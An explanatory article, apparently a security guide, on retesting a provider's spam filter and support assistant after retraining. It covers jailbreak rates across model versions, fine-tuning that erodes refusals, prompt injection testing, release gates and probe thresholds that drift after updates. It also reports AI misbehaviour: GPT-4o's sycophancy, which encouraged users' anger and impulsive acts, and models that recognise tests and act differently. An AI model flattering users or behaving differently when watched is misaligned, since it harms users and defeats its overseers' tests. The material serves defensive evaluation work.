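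Changing the instructions did not solve the problem either. When Fetterman told Foundation-Sec to judge each script by its overall purpose, it caught the four scripts it had missed in that family, but its misses in a group of 43 other rewritten scripts rose from 5 to 12. Cisco, Fetterman's employer, warns security teams that a prompt that fixes one weakness may only move the problem elsewhere. The same risk applies to the mail provider's support assistant, whose standing prompt is often the quickest thing to change after an attack.

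### How harmless data weakens safeguards

Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data contains nothing harmful. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on general collections of questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. In an early experiment by Cisco, versions of Llama 2 with further training in biomedicine, finance and law gave harmful answers to 26% to 28% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original.

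Newer measurements confirm the effect but show that its size varies. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested 150 saved versions of two small models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on either of two collections of harmless questions and answers made both models much more likely to comply. One model complied with 73% of the requests after one training run and 82% after another that differed only in its random starting point.

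Fraser and colleagues then fine-tuned one model on its own answers to the same questions, which did much less harm. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from the unfamiliar content or style of the new answers, not from fine-tuning itself.

The type of harmless data matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of ordinary harmless data in its tests as comparatively modest. It reports a much larger effect when the training examples were harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, paired with helpful answers. The model could learn from these to refuse less in general, including when a request was harmful.

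This did not happen every time. In two experiments, the original model refused over 90% of the training requests. After fine-tuning, one version complied with 69% of harmful requests and the other with only 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model could learn a narrow rule that fitted the training examples without changing its general tendency to refuse. They ran each experiment once, but the gap is far larger than the variation Fraser and colleagues saw between runs.

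The mail provider could create such data with good intentions. Suppose its support assistant refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen session because the word sounds violent. Staff might collect hundreds of wrongly refused requests like this, pair them with correct answers, and add them to the next quarter's fine-tuning data. Each example would pass a check for harmful content, but together they could make the assistant more willing to answer requests it should refuse.

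A content filter is unlikely to stop harmless fine-tuning data from weakening a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* notes that harmless examples which weaken safeguards are harder to screen out than openly harmful ones. It also summarises research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the parameters. *DataShield* (2026), a study of ways to filter fine-tuning data, found that after harmless fine-tuning, models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but were more inclined to comply.

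The outcome also depends on how developers fine-tune the model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. Medical fine-tuning consistently improved safety in one family, UltraMedical, but reduced it in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe.

Most of these experiments measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. The mail provider may care more about prompt injection, where its assistant obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email. Those instructions can look innocent. A retrained model might still refuse harmful requests but become worse at resisting prompt injection, or the reverse, so the provider needs to measure both.

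### Do newer language models resist attacks better?

Mitra's results for Gemma show that a later generation can lose earlier gains in resistance. With a new search for attacks against each generation, the attack success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, although three runs per model are too few to establish the ranking. Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images, so that can't be the whole explanation.

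The models' weak points also changed between versions. The success rate of attacks using cybercrime requests fell from 83.3% in Gemma 3 to 1.9% in Gemma 4. For misinformation requests, it rose from 16.7% in Gemma 2 to 79.6% in Gemma 3, then fell to 52.8% in Gemma 4. These category figures are less reliable than the overall ranking because a small language model classified which answers were harmful, and a larger one agreed with only 74% of the harmful verdicts it checked.

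*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. One attack used another language model to revise its prompts in response to the target's answers, and the other made a single attempt at persuasion. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

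| Model | Repeated revision | Single persuasion attempt | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest to attack, and persuasion accounted for nearly all of the gap between it and Opus 4.8. But Franco tested it some months after the others and used a newer model to write the attacks, so the result may reflect a stronger attacker as well as a weaker target. The mail provider can avoid this ambiguity by also running any new attack tool against the old version of its assistant.

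*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) also found mixed results when it tested nine models and their successors on the same 40 scenarios, which put agents under pressure to break rules in pursuit of a goal. Violations became less common in five successors and more common in four. The scenarios involved no attacker, but the results suggest that an upgrade can make an agent less reliable about following rules.

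Comparing only the first and latest versions can hide a temporary decline. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined the security of code written by successive language models. In three model families, the gap between working code and secure code narrowed overall but widened at the middle version. An organisation that deployed one of those middle versions would have faced the extra risk.

Some changes between versions are due to chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 models with a billion parameters each. They compared how often each jailbreak worked on different models, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. When they repeated only the safety training, with the same examples in a different order, the correlation was 0.984. When the models came from separate runs of the original training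 on the same data, it fell to 0.811. Using different data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779.

The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67% of model pairs that shared the original training run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. The mail provider can therefore rely more on last quarter's ranking of attacks if its support assistant still uses the same base model. Even then, the top attack may stay the same less than 67% of the time, because the provider's quarterly fine-tuning uses new conversations, whereas Chang and colleagues only changed the order of the old examples. After a change of base model, a different attack will probably be the most effective.

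### Closing old holes and repairing new ones

Keeping the old model is also risky, because its known weaknesses remain. In the 1,000-message example, retraining stops 55 attacks that used to succeed, more than twice the number that newly succeed. Gemma 4 was the hardest generation to attack in Mitra's tests. Simple disguises such as codes and role-play succeeded in no more than 0.17% of Franco's attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which suggests that developers can largely block familiar methods.

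Some regressions are also cheap to repair. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, collected methods for restoring a fine-tuned language model's safeguards into one software library and sorted them into four groups:

- Patching changes the parameters directly. In its simplest form, the developer subtracts a base model's parameters from those of a safety-trained version and uses the difference to correct the fine-tuned model. This takes seconds and needs no further training, but the developer must have all three models.
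- Constrained fine-tuning repeats the fine-tuning with an extra penalty for weakening the safeguards. It takes hours and requires the original fine-tuning data.
- Unlearning trains the finished model not to produce particular harmful content. The developer needs examples of that content. Other researchers have recovered unlearned behaviour with light fine-tuning, so the mail provider's next quarterly update could undo the repair.
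- Steering leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the model's internal calculations while it produces an answer. It has to run every time someone uses the model.

A provider that fine-tunes through a supplier's online service may not have access to the parameters, which it would need for patching. Whatever repair method it uses, it should also check how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests. Seth and colleagues note that a higher refusal rate alone does not prove a model is safer, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

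Restoring the old spam filter would be the simplest way to fix the 25 new failures, but it would bring back the 55 old ones. The provider could instead run both filters for a while and block any message that either one flags. A spammer would then need a single disguise that fools both. If the team's searches were thorough, that is possible for at most 45 of the 1,000 messages, the ones on which both filters failed. Running both filters would take more computing and block more legitimate mail, because each message would have to get past both.

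## What should be tested before a retrained model replaces the old one?

Running both filters at once buys time, but the mail provider must eventually decide whether the new one is fit to work alone. A release gate is the set of checks that a retrained model must pass before it replaces the old one. Quick checks come first, so that a bad model can fail before the provider spends days attacking it:

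1. Verify the origin of the training data and the model file, including the file's signature.
2. Rerun past attacks.
3. Search for fresh attacks adapted to the new model.
4. Add tests for techniques catalogued since the last release.
5. Compare the new model with the old one, attack by attack.
6. Release the new model to a small share of traffic.
7. Keep the old model ready for a rollback.

The provider should write down before testing which results will stop a release. A team that sets the limit after seeing the results, with a launch close, can nearly always find a reason to accept them.

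### Tying the tests to one file

A test result applies only to the model file that was tested. Fraser and colleagues found that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce models that are not equally safe, so a provider can't test one file and release another trained the same way.

A digital signature prevents such a mix-up. When training finishes, the training system calculates a digest of every file that affects the model's behaviour. These include the parameters, any adapter, the standing prompt and the tokeniser, which splits text into the units a language model reads. The system lists the digests in a manifest, along with a digest of the training data. A separate signing service then signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the manifest has not changed, but only the holder of the private key can sign a new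 one. The gate checks the signature, recalculates each digest from the files it has received and stops if any differ.

The provider can add another signature once the model has passed the gate, and set its servers to check for it whenever they load a model. An intruder who slipped a file into the registry would then also need the gate's signing key to get it loaded. The servers would reject a model that an engineer compressed after testing, because compression would change its digest. That is inconvenient, but the provider should be testing the compressed file anyway.

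Staff can also use the manifest to confirm that the digest matches the dataset they inspected, that every source is on the approved list, and that no source has supplied more examples than its limit allows.

### Past attacks and fresh ones

The provider then runs its regression suite, which should contain every attack it has found or suffered. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar practice of turning known failures into fixed tests that catch regressions between versions. For each attack, the provider needs to store the input, the model version on which it worked, the correct outcome and the relevant catalogue entry. The suite also needs legitimate mail to test whether the new filter blocks too much of it.

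For the support assistant, the position of an attack matters as well as its wording. Zhang and colleagues distinguish instructions in a user's message from those in retrieved documents and tool results, and note that a model is more likely to follow text near the end of its input. An instruction that fails in a customer's first email might work in the last tool result, so testers should try it in several places. They should also repeat each attempt, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If an injection works one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, while ten runs have about an 11% chance of all missing it.

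Stored attacks become outdated, as Mitra's replayed Gemma jailbreaks showed, and training on them can make them even less reliable as tests. If the filter team adds stored attacks to its training data, the next filter may pass because it has learned those particular messages, and a spammer who changes a few words could still get through. The provider can keep part of the test suite away from the people who train the model and replace any tests they have seen.

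The fresh search is therefore a better measure of the new model's resistance. Testers should set the same limit for both models in advance, for example 2,000 attempted alterations per message. They should also use a stronger attack than the one used in training. Angioni and colleagues trained their image classifiers against a fast attack that calculates each alteration in one step, but tested them with an attack that refines each alteration over 50 steps. Testing with the fast attack could have made the classifiers look more resistant than they were.

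MITRE will usually have published about three ATLAS releases since the assistant's last quarterly fine-tuning. The team turns each relevant new technique into a test, as it did for poisoned tools, and runs it on both the old and new models. If only the new model fails, its release should wait. If both fail, keeping the old model doesn't protect customers, because they are already using a system with that weakness. The provider should fix the live system at once, perhaps by disconnecting a tool, and decide separately whether to release the new model.

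### How many attacks are enough?

Suppose attacks succeed against the old assistant 1% of the time, and the provider wants to know whether fine-tuning has raised the rate to 2%. A common standard is a 5% significance level, which means the test will wrongly report a change 5% of the time if the rate has not changed, and 80% power, which means it will detect a change 80% of the time if the rate has doubled.

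For two separate sets of attempts, the number needed for each model is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance level and power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the calculation is:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

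The same formula gives very different numbers for other changes:

| Old success rate | New success rate | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,700 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |

A test of 200 attacks can show that a model has become much more vulnerable, but it will probably miss a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 2%. Published scores have the same limitation. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists success rates measured by the security company Gray Swan for attacks that try to change a model's behaviour. They range from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model. Reliably detecting a difference as small as the one between the two Gemini models would take about 92,000 attempts on each.

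Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may not be zero. If it were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A rate much above 1% is therefore hard to reconcile with 300 failures, and the upper 95% confidence bound is about 1%. When no attempts succeed, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

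Independent attempts are hard to produce. If testers write 30 attacks and make ten near-copies of each, all ten may succeed or fail together. The 300 attempts then provide only about as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound on the success rate is close to 10%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack tested, and an attacker may use another kind. Even a true success rate of 1% gives little protection against someone who can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

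Scoring errors can also hide a change or create the appearance of one. If an automated judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, a model with a true attack success rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of about 2%. Using the same judge for both models helps only if it makes the same mistakes on both, and fine-tuning may change the style of the answers enough to alter the judge's mistakes. When there are only a few dozen apparent successes, staff should read all of them, along with a sample of the apparent failures.

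### Why a better average is not enough

The 1,000-message test described earlier used the same messages on both spam filters, which allows a more precise comparison. McNemar's test ignores the cases where both filters resisted the attack or both failed, because those cases don't show which filter is better. That leaves the 55 attacks that only the new filter stops and the 25 that only the old filter stops. If the filters were equally resistant, these 80 cases should split roughly in half. The test statistic is:

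(55 − 25)² / (55 + 25) = 900 / 80 = 11.25

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. A value of 11.25 or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so the new filter is almost certainly better on average against attacks of this kind. Treating the results as two unrelated samples, with success rates of 10% and 7%, would give a statistic of only about 5.8.

Pairing can also reduce the number of attacks needed. If an update lets 1.5% of attacks succeed that used to fail, and stops 0.5% that used to succeed, the attack success rate rises by one percentage point. A paired test can detect that rise with about 1,600 attacks run on both models, instead of 2,300 for each model.

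McNemar's test only shows whether fixes outnumber breakages by more than chance would explain, so the significant result doesn't show that the 25 new failures are harmless. In a test of 10,000 messages, an update that fixed 550 cases and broke 450 would also be significant, with a statistic of 10, but it would give spammers 450 new ways through. Spammers are also likely to copy a disguise once one of them finds that it works, rather than choose disguises at random from the test set.

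Splitting the results by type of harm may change the decision. Suppose 20 of the 80 changed cases are phishing messages, and the new filter fixes 5 of them but breaks 15. For phishing alone, the statistic is (15 − 5)² / 20 = 5, a significant change for the worse. The other 60 cases, 50 fixed and 10 broken, are mostly nuisance advertisements. The overall improvement would hide a loss of protection against the more damaging attack. Checking many categories will produce some significant results by chance, so more phishing tests are needed before anyone rejects the filter.

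The provider can also limit how many cases the new model gets wrong that the old one got right. Angioni and colleagues express this as minimising the new model's average error while keeping its error on cases the old model handled correctly within a small allowance, *ε*. Setting *ε* to zero would permit no regressions, but they recommend a slightly larger value in practice because data are noisy and a model can't fit every case.

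Given enough data, training under such a limit provably approaches the best model that satisfies it. The remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The proof assumes that training examples and future cases come from the same distribution. Spammers who adapt to the filter break that assumption, so a filter that stayed within its limit during testing may exceed it in use.

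A sensible release test could allow no unexplained new failures on phishing but accept a few on harmless advertisements. For each of the 25 cases, staff would look for the cause, estimate how easily a spammer could reuse the disguise, and check whether a separate rule could block it. If a rule works, the provider can release the new filter with it and keep the 55 fixes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

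Pre-release tests can miss a regression even without an attacker, as happened with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks on a model update before launch. Automated tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and specialists spent time talking to the model. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. A small number of real users then tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions on measures such as ratings and patterns of use.

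OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some specialists thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive measurements over the specialists' impressions and launched the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing before release therefore has to cover the combined model, even if each change has already passed.

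Ratings may also explain why the A/B test was so reassuring, because training rewarded the model for earning good ratings and the test then judged it by the same kind of ratings. The mail provider would make this mistake if it trained its filter on "not spam" reports and then judged the filter by counting such reports.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, then started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

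OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and decided that issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems could block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase before some releases for users who wanted to give feedback. These changes address the gap OpenAI found, but they could still miss a regression that nobody has thought to measure.

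### Releasing to a few users and keeping a way back

The mail provider can start a staged release without affecting customers by running the new spam filter in shadow mode. The new filter scores live messages, but only the old filter's decisions take effect, and staff examine the messages the two disagree on. Shadow mode works less well for the support assistant, because customers reply only to the old version's answers and staff can't observe how they would have replied to the new version's.

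Next, the provider gives the new filter a small share of real traffic, such as 1%, and raises the share in steps. This limits the damage from a bad release, but rare attacks are hard to detect in a small share. At ten million messages a day, 1% is 100,000 messages. If 500 phishing messages normally get past the filter each day, about five will be in that share. If the failure rate doubled, the average would rise to ten, but the count would still be below ten on nearly half of days by chance. Staff would also have to find the missed messages before they could count them.

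A quiet first day is also weak evidence because attackers may not have noticed the new model yet. The provider should hold each step long enough to search for attacks on the live system, and use a sample that includes every language and customer group. For the support assistant, the provider should assign each customer account to one version. If it assigned each conversation at random, an attacker could keep starting conversations until one reached the weaker version.

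To be able to roll back, the provider has to keep the old model file and the matching tokeniser, prompt, retrieval index, tool permissions and alarm thresholds, as well as server software that can still run them. It should practise the rollback, time it, and decide which measurements will trigger one and who can order it outside working hours. One OpenAI rollback took 24 hours. If a provider released a new version every five hours, four more would be due in that time unless someone also stopped the scheduled releases.

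Keeping only one previous version may not be enough. If the provider discovers gradual poisoning in the third week of the attack, the previous week's model will be poisoned too. The provider should keep several months of versions, with the data records that show which versions came before the attack.

Returning to the old model doesn't undo the effects of the faulty one. Customers may have received phishing emails or improper refunds, and the faulty version may have collected misleading feedback, which the provider should keep out of the next training set until staff have checked it. If criminals are exploiting a weakness in the old model, the rollback plan also needs a temporary defence against that attack.

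### Full retests and short ones

Running the full gate for every change would make weekly retraining expensive and might discourage staff from fixing urgent problems. The provider can match the amount of testing to what has changed:

| Change | Reasonable test |
|---|---|
| Weekly filter retraining with the same method and data sources | Signature check, regression suite, a limited fresh search and a paired comparison |
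| Rewritten prompt or new help pages | Regression suite and fresh prompt-injection tests |
| Compression or new server software | Regression suite and a comparison with the version already tested |
| Quarterly fine-tuning on new conversations | Full gate |
| New training method or major data source | Full gate |
| New tool or wider permissions | Full gate for every action the assistant can now take |
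| New base model | Full gate, with attack searches started from scratch |

A change of base model needs the most testing because old attack rankings carry over poorly, as Chang and colleagues found. Fetterman's tests showed that even a small prompt edit can move a weakness elsewhere, so prompt edits should also be tested with some new attacks.

Triggering tests by events makes sense because risk tends to change when the system does. If the provider ran full tests only once a quarter, a change made at a random time would wait an average of six and a half weeks to be tested. A trigger starts the test before the change reaches customers. Useful triggers include each item in the table, a relevant new attack technique and a security incident. Zhang and colleagues also list refreshed retrieval indexes and changed configurations as sources of drift.

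However, triggers depend on someone noticing an event and recognising that it matters. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Minor changes can also add up without any of them triggering a full test. Testing on a fixed schedule catches these, along with new attacks on an unchanged model. It also gives the provider regular measurements to compare over time.

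Combining short and full tests covers more cases. The provider could run short tests on each new version of the filter, a full test of the filter each month and a full test of the assistant each quarter, with extra full tests after major changes. Laws may require further retesting after some changes. A company that releases a version every five hours could require each release to pass a short automated test and run a full test on one version a week. It would release about 33 more versions between full tests, so it would need to be able to return to the last version that passed a full test.

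### When a model recognises the test

A capable language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case the pre-release test doesn't measure how it will behave with customers. A spam filter doesn't have this problem as long as test messages reach it with the same information as real ones, because it processes both the same way.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence on this in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test.

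A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

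Models can also look less safe in a test they recognise than in real use. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use.

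The models' success seemed to depend more on what they identified as the test's purpose than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified the purpose as checking whether they respected warnings, but in only 22.8% when they misidentified it as measuring resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated genuine warnings as an attack. The test and real cases were only roughly comparable, and six models are too few to show how common the pattern is.

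The mail provider's comparison between an old assistant and a new one could be misleading if the new one recognises more of the tests. A fall in the attack success rate may then reflect the new assistant's caution during tests rather than its resistance in normal use. OpenAI notes that a test that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so the two assistants may interpret the same tests differently.

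The provider can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real support conversations with private details removed. Infobae reports that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a test even when the conversation is genuine, so the simulated tools must also behave consistently. Testers can run each attack in both an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one. If the success rates differ widely, the provider should rely more on the realistic result and start the staged release with a smaller share of customers.

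## What happens to detectors and alarm thresholds when the model changes?

Retraining can break a provider's alarms even if the new model passes every release test. Most alarms go off when a score for how suspicious an input looks reaches a threshold. If the scores come from the model, retraining changes them, but the threshold stays where staff set it for the old model.

Suppose the support assistant handles a million requests a day and staff chose a threshold that flagged 0.1% of normal requests, or 1,000 false alarms a day. After fine-tuning, normal requests score slightly higher, and the unchanged monitor flags 0.5% of them, or 5,000 a day. At three minutes per alarm, checking them takes 250 hours a day instead of 50. Staff may start closing alarms without reading them.

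A small shift in scores is enough to cause this. If normal scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 0.1% of them lies 3.09 standard deviations above the average. Raising every score by about half a standard deviation produces the 5,000 alarms. Lowering every score by the same amount makes the monitor miss more attacks, though the drop in false alarms to about 160 a day may look like an improvement. If attacks score four standard deviations above normal requests on average, with the same spread, the share of attacks caught falls from 82% to 65%.

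The AUROC, a common measure of detectors, would not change in either case, because moving all the scores together keeps them in the same order. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A team that checked only the AUROC after retraining would conclude that the monitor still worked.

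### Which monitors depend on the old model?

| Monitor | What it uses | Effect of retraining the model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The model's own score | Direct; the threshold needs resetting |
| Outlier detector on internal representations | Distance from the representations of normal inputs | Direct; the normal region needs refitting, then the threshold |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | Direct; the probe may need repair, then a new threshold |
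| Separate input filter | The text of the request | None on its scores |
| Separate output filter | The text of the answer | Indirect, if the new model writes differently |
| Query-sequence detector | The number, timing and similarity of requests | Indirect, if users behave differently |

The spam filter's confidence threshold is the simplest case. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes converting each new version's raw scores to a fixed scale, where a threshold of 0.5 always flags 0.1% of harmless inputs and 0.3 flags 1%. Rules elsewhere in the mail system can then keep the same thresholds after every retraining.

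Berlin tested this method on a model for detecting card fraud. A raw-score threshold of 0.0207 flagged 0.1% of harmless transactions, but flagging only 0.01% required a threshold of 0.9993, so raw scores were a poor guide to how unusual a transaction was. On harmless transactions held back from the calibration, the translated thresholds produced false-alarm rates within 2.3% of their targets, for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. The test used one model, not a series of retrained ones. The method also controls only false alarms, so a new filter that catches fewer attacks could still meet every false-alarm target.

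Outlier detectors need more work when the model changes. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and the detector raises an alarm when this representation is far from those of normal inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the distance from clusters in the training data or from past harmless queries. Fine-tuning can change the representation of the same question, so the stored clusters no longer match the representations of normal inputs. Retraining the assistant does not change the representations if a separate, unchanged model computes them.

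*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that uses a classifier's internal layers to identify manipulated images. The paper advises that larger model changes may require refitting parts of the detector before resetting its threshold. After calibration on 5,000 harmless images, the detector flagged 5.58% of new harmless images against a target of 5%. This shows how closely calibration can meet its target on a fixed classifier, but not how far retraining would move the detector's scores.

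In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a shift in the representations behind a toxic-comment classifier by adding noise to them. The classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Average confidence would therefore have been a poor warning of the failure.

The noise may have been much larger than Sahoo and colleagues report. They describe it as about 2% of the representation's length, but their formula adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 numbers, which comes to about 60% of the length (0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6). Real updates also change representations less randomly, so the experiment can't predict what fine-tuning would do.

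Detectors of suspicious query sequences do not usually need the model's parameters. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) looks for groups of accounts whose requests seem harmless individually but together map out a service. It set its threshold at the third-highest score among 299 streams of harmless web traffic, for a 1% false-alarm target. Retraining the assistant would not change that calculation, but if the new version were worse, customers might rephrase their questions several times, and the repetition could look like probing. A detector that also counts refusals or looks for answers close to a decision boundary would depend on the model directly.

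### What happened to probes after real updates

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model already produces these numbers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has used probes against misuse in its Gemini models.

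In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then applied the unchanged probe and threshold to a newer version of the model. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates to public models, testing two of the updates on two sets of prompts.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of eighteen tests, fell by at least half in one and changed less in the other seven. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At a million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The AUROC in that test fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

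Alarms became less frequent in only one test, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2. False alarms dropped by about 95%, but the probe also caught only 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%. The AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. One case can't show how common this failure is, but it shows that a monitor that raises fewer alarms after an update needs checking as much as one that raises more.

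Large shifts were more common in the first group of tests, where eight of nine thresholds failed. Most of those updates turned a basic text-predicting model into one that follows instructions. Only three of nine thresholds failed in the second group, which is closer to the mail provider's situation. Most updates in that group were to models that already followed instructions. The two groups also presented prompts in different ways, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

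Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one model on three datasets. On a logarithmic scale, threshold errors were 5.4 to 7 times as large after training on the two safety datasets as after training on the third, a general set of instructions. The errors were larger after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400. Each condition had a single training run, and one safety dataset contained some of the test prompts, though the other gave similar results. A provider that fine-tunes its assistant to close a security hole should therefore recheck its probes, even if the fine-tuning is brief.

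*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that fine-tuning often damages the ranking itself. The study ran 2,520 tests across two models, four kinds of probe and 12 kinds of update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, depending on the method, but in only 0.8% to 3.3% after compression. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large falls in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes related to refusals. Many tests differed only in the layer or random sample used, so the study provides fewer than 2,520 independent results.

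Shire and Kim found no drop that large in their 18 main tests or in the average results for their nine fine-tuned models. The studies used different models, prompts and ways of reading the activations, and nobody has established which of these differences explains the conflicting results. In these studies, the information that probes read from the activations usually survived the update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

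Retraining a probe requires labelled examples, so Duan also tried a repair that doesn't. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 damaged probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70.

However, Shire and Kim found that realigning a probe can repair its ranking but leave its threshold wrong. The false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one common type of map, and in 13 of 27 with another. A provider should therefore reset the threshold after realigning a probe.

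Probes can also be built to move between models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its distances from several hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. After an update, the provider runs the anchors through the new model and keeps the same probe. These probes degraded less than ordinary probes after updates. When moved to entirely different models, they kept on average at least 85% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded chance (0.5). A probe that kept exactly 85% would fall from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.84.

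*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that ordinary probes could still rank prompts after a model had learned from another model's answers. But Shire and Kim note that the transferred probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Even without an update, a monitor that ranks cases well can miss many of them at its alarm threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64.2% of cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

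Shire and Kim's models had at most nine billion parameters and Duan's at most seven billion, which is small by current standards. Both studies tested probes on collections of prompts, not on a company's live traffic during an update.

### Filters that stay the same while attacks change

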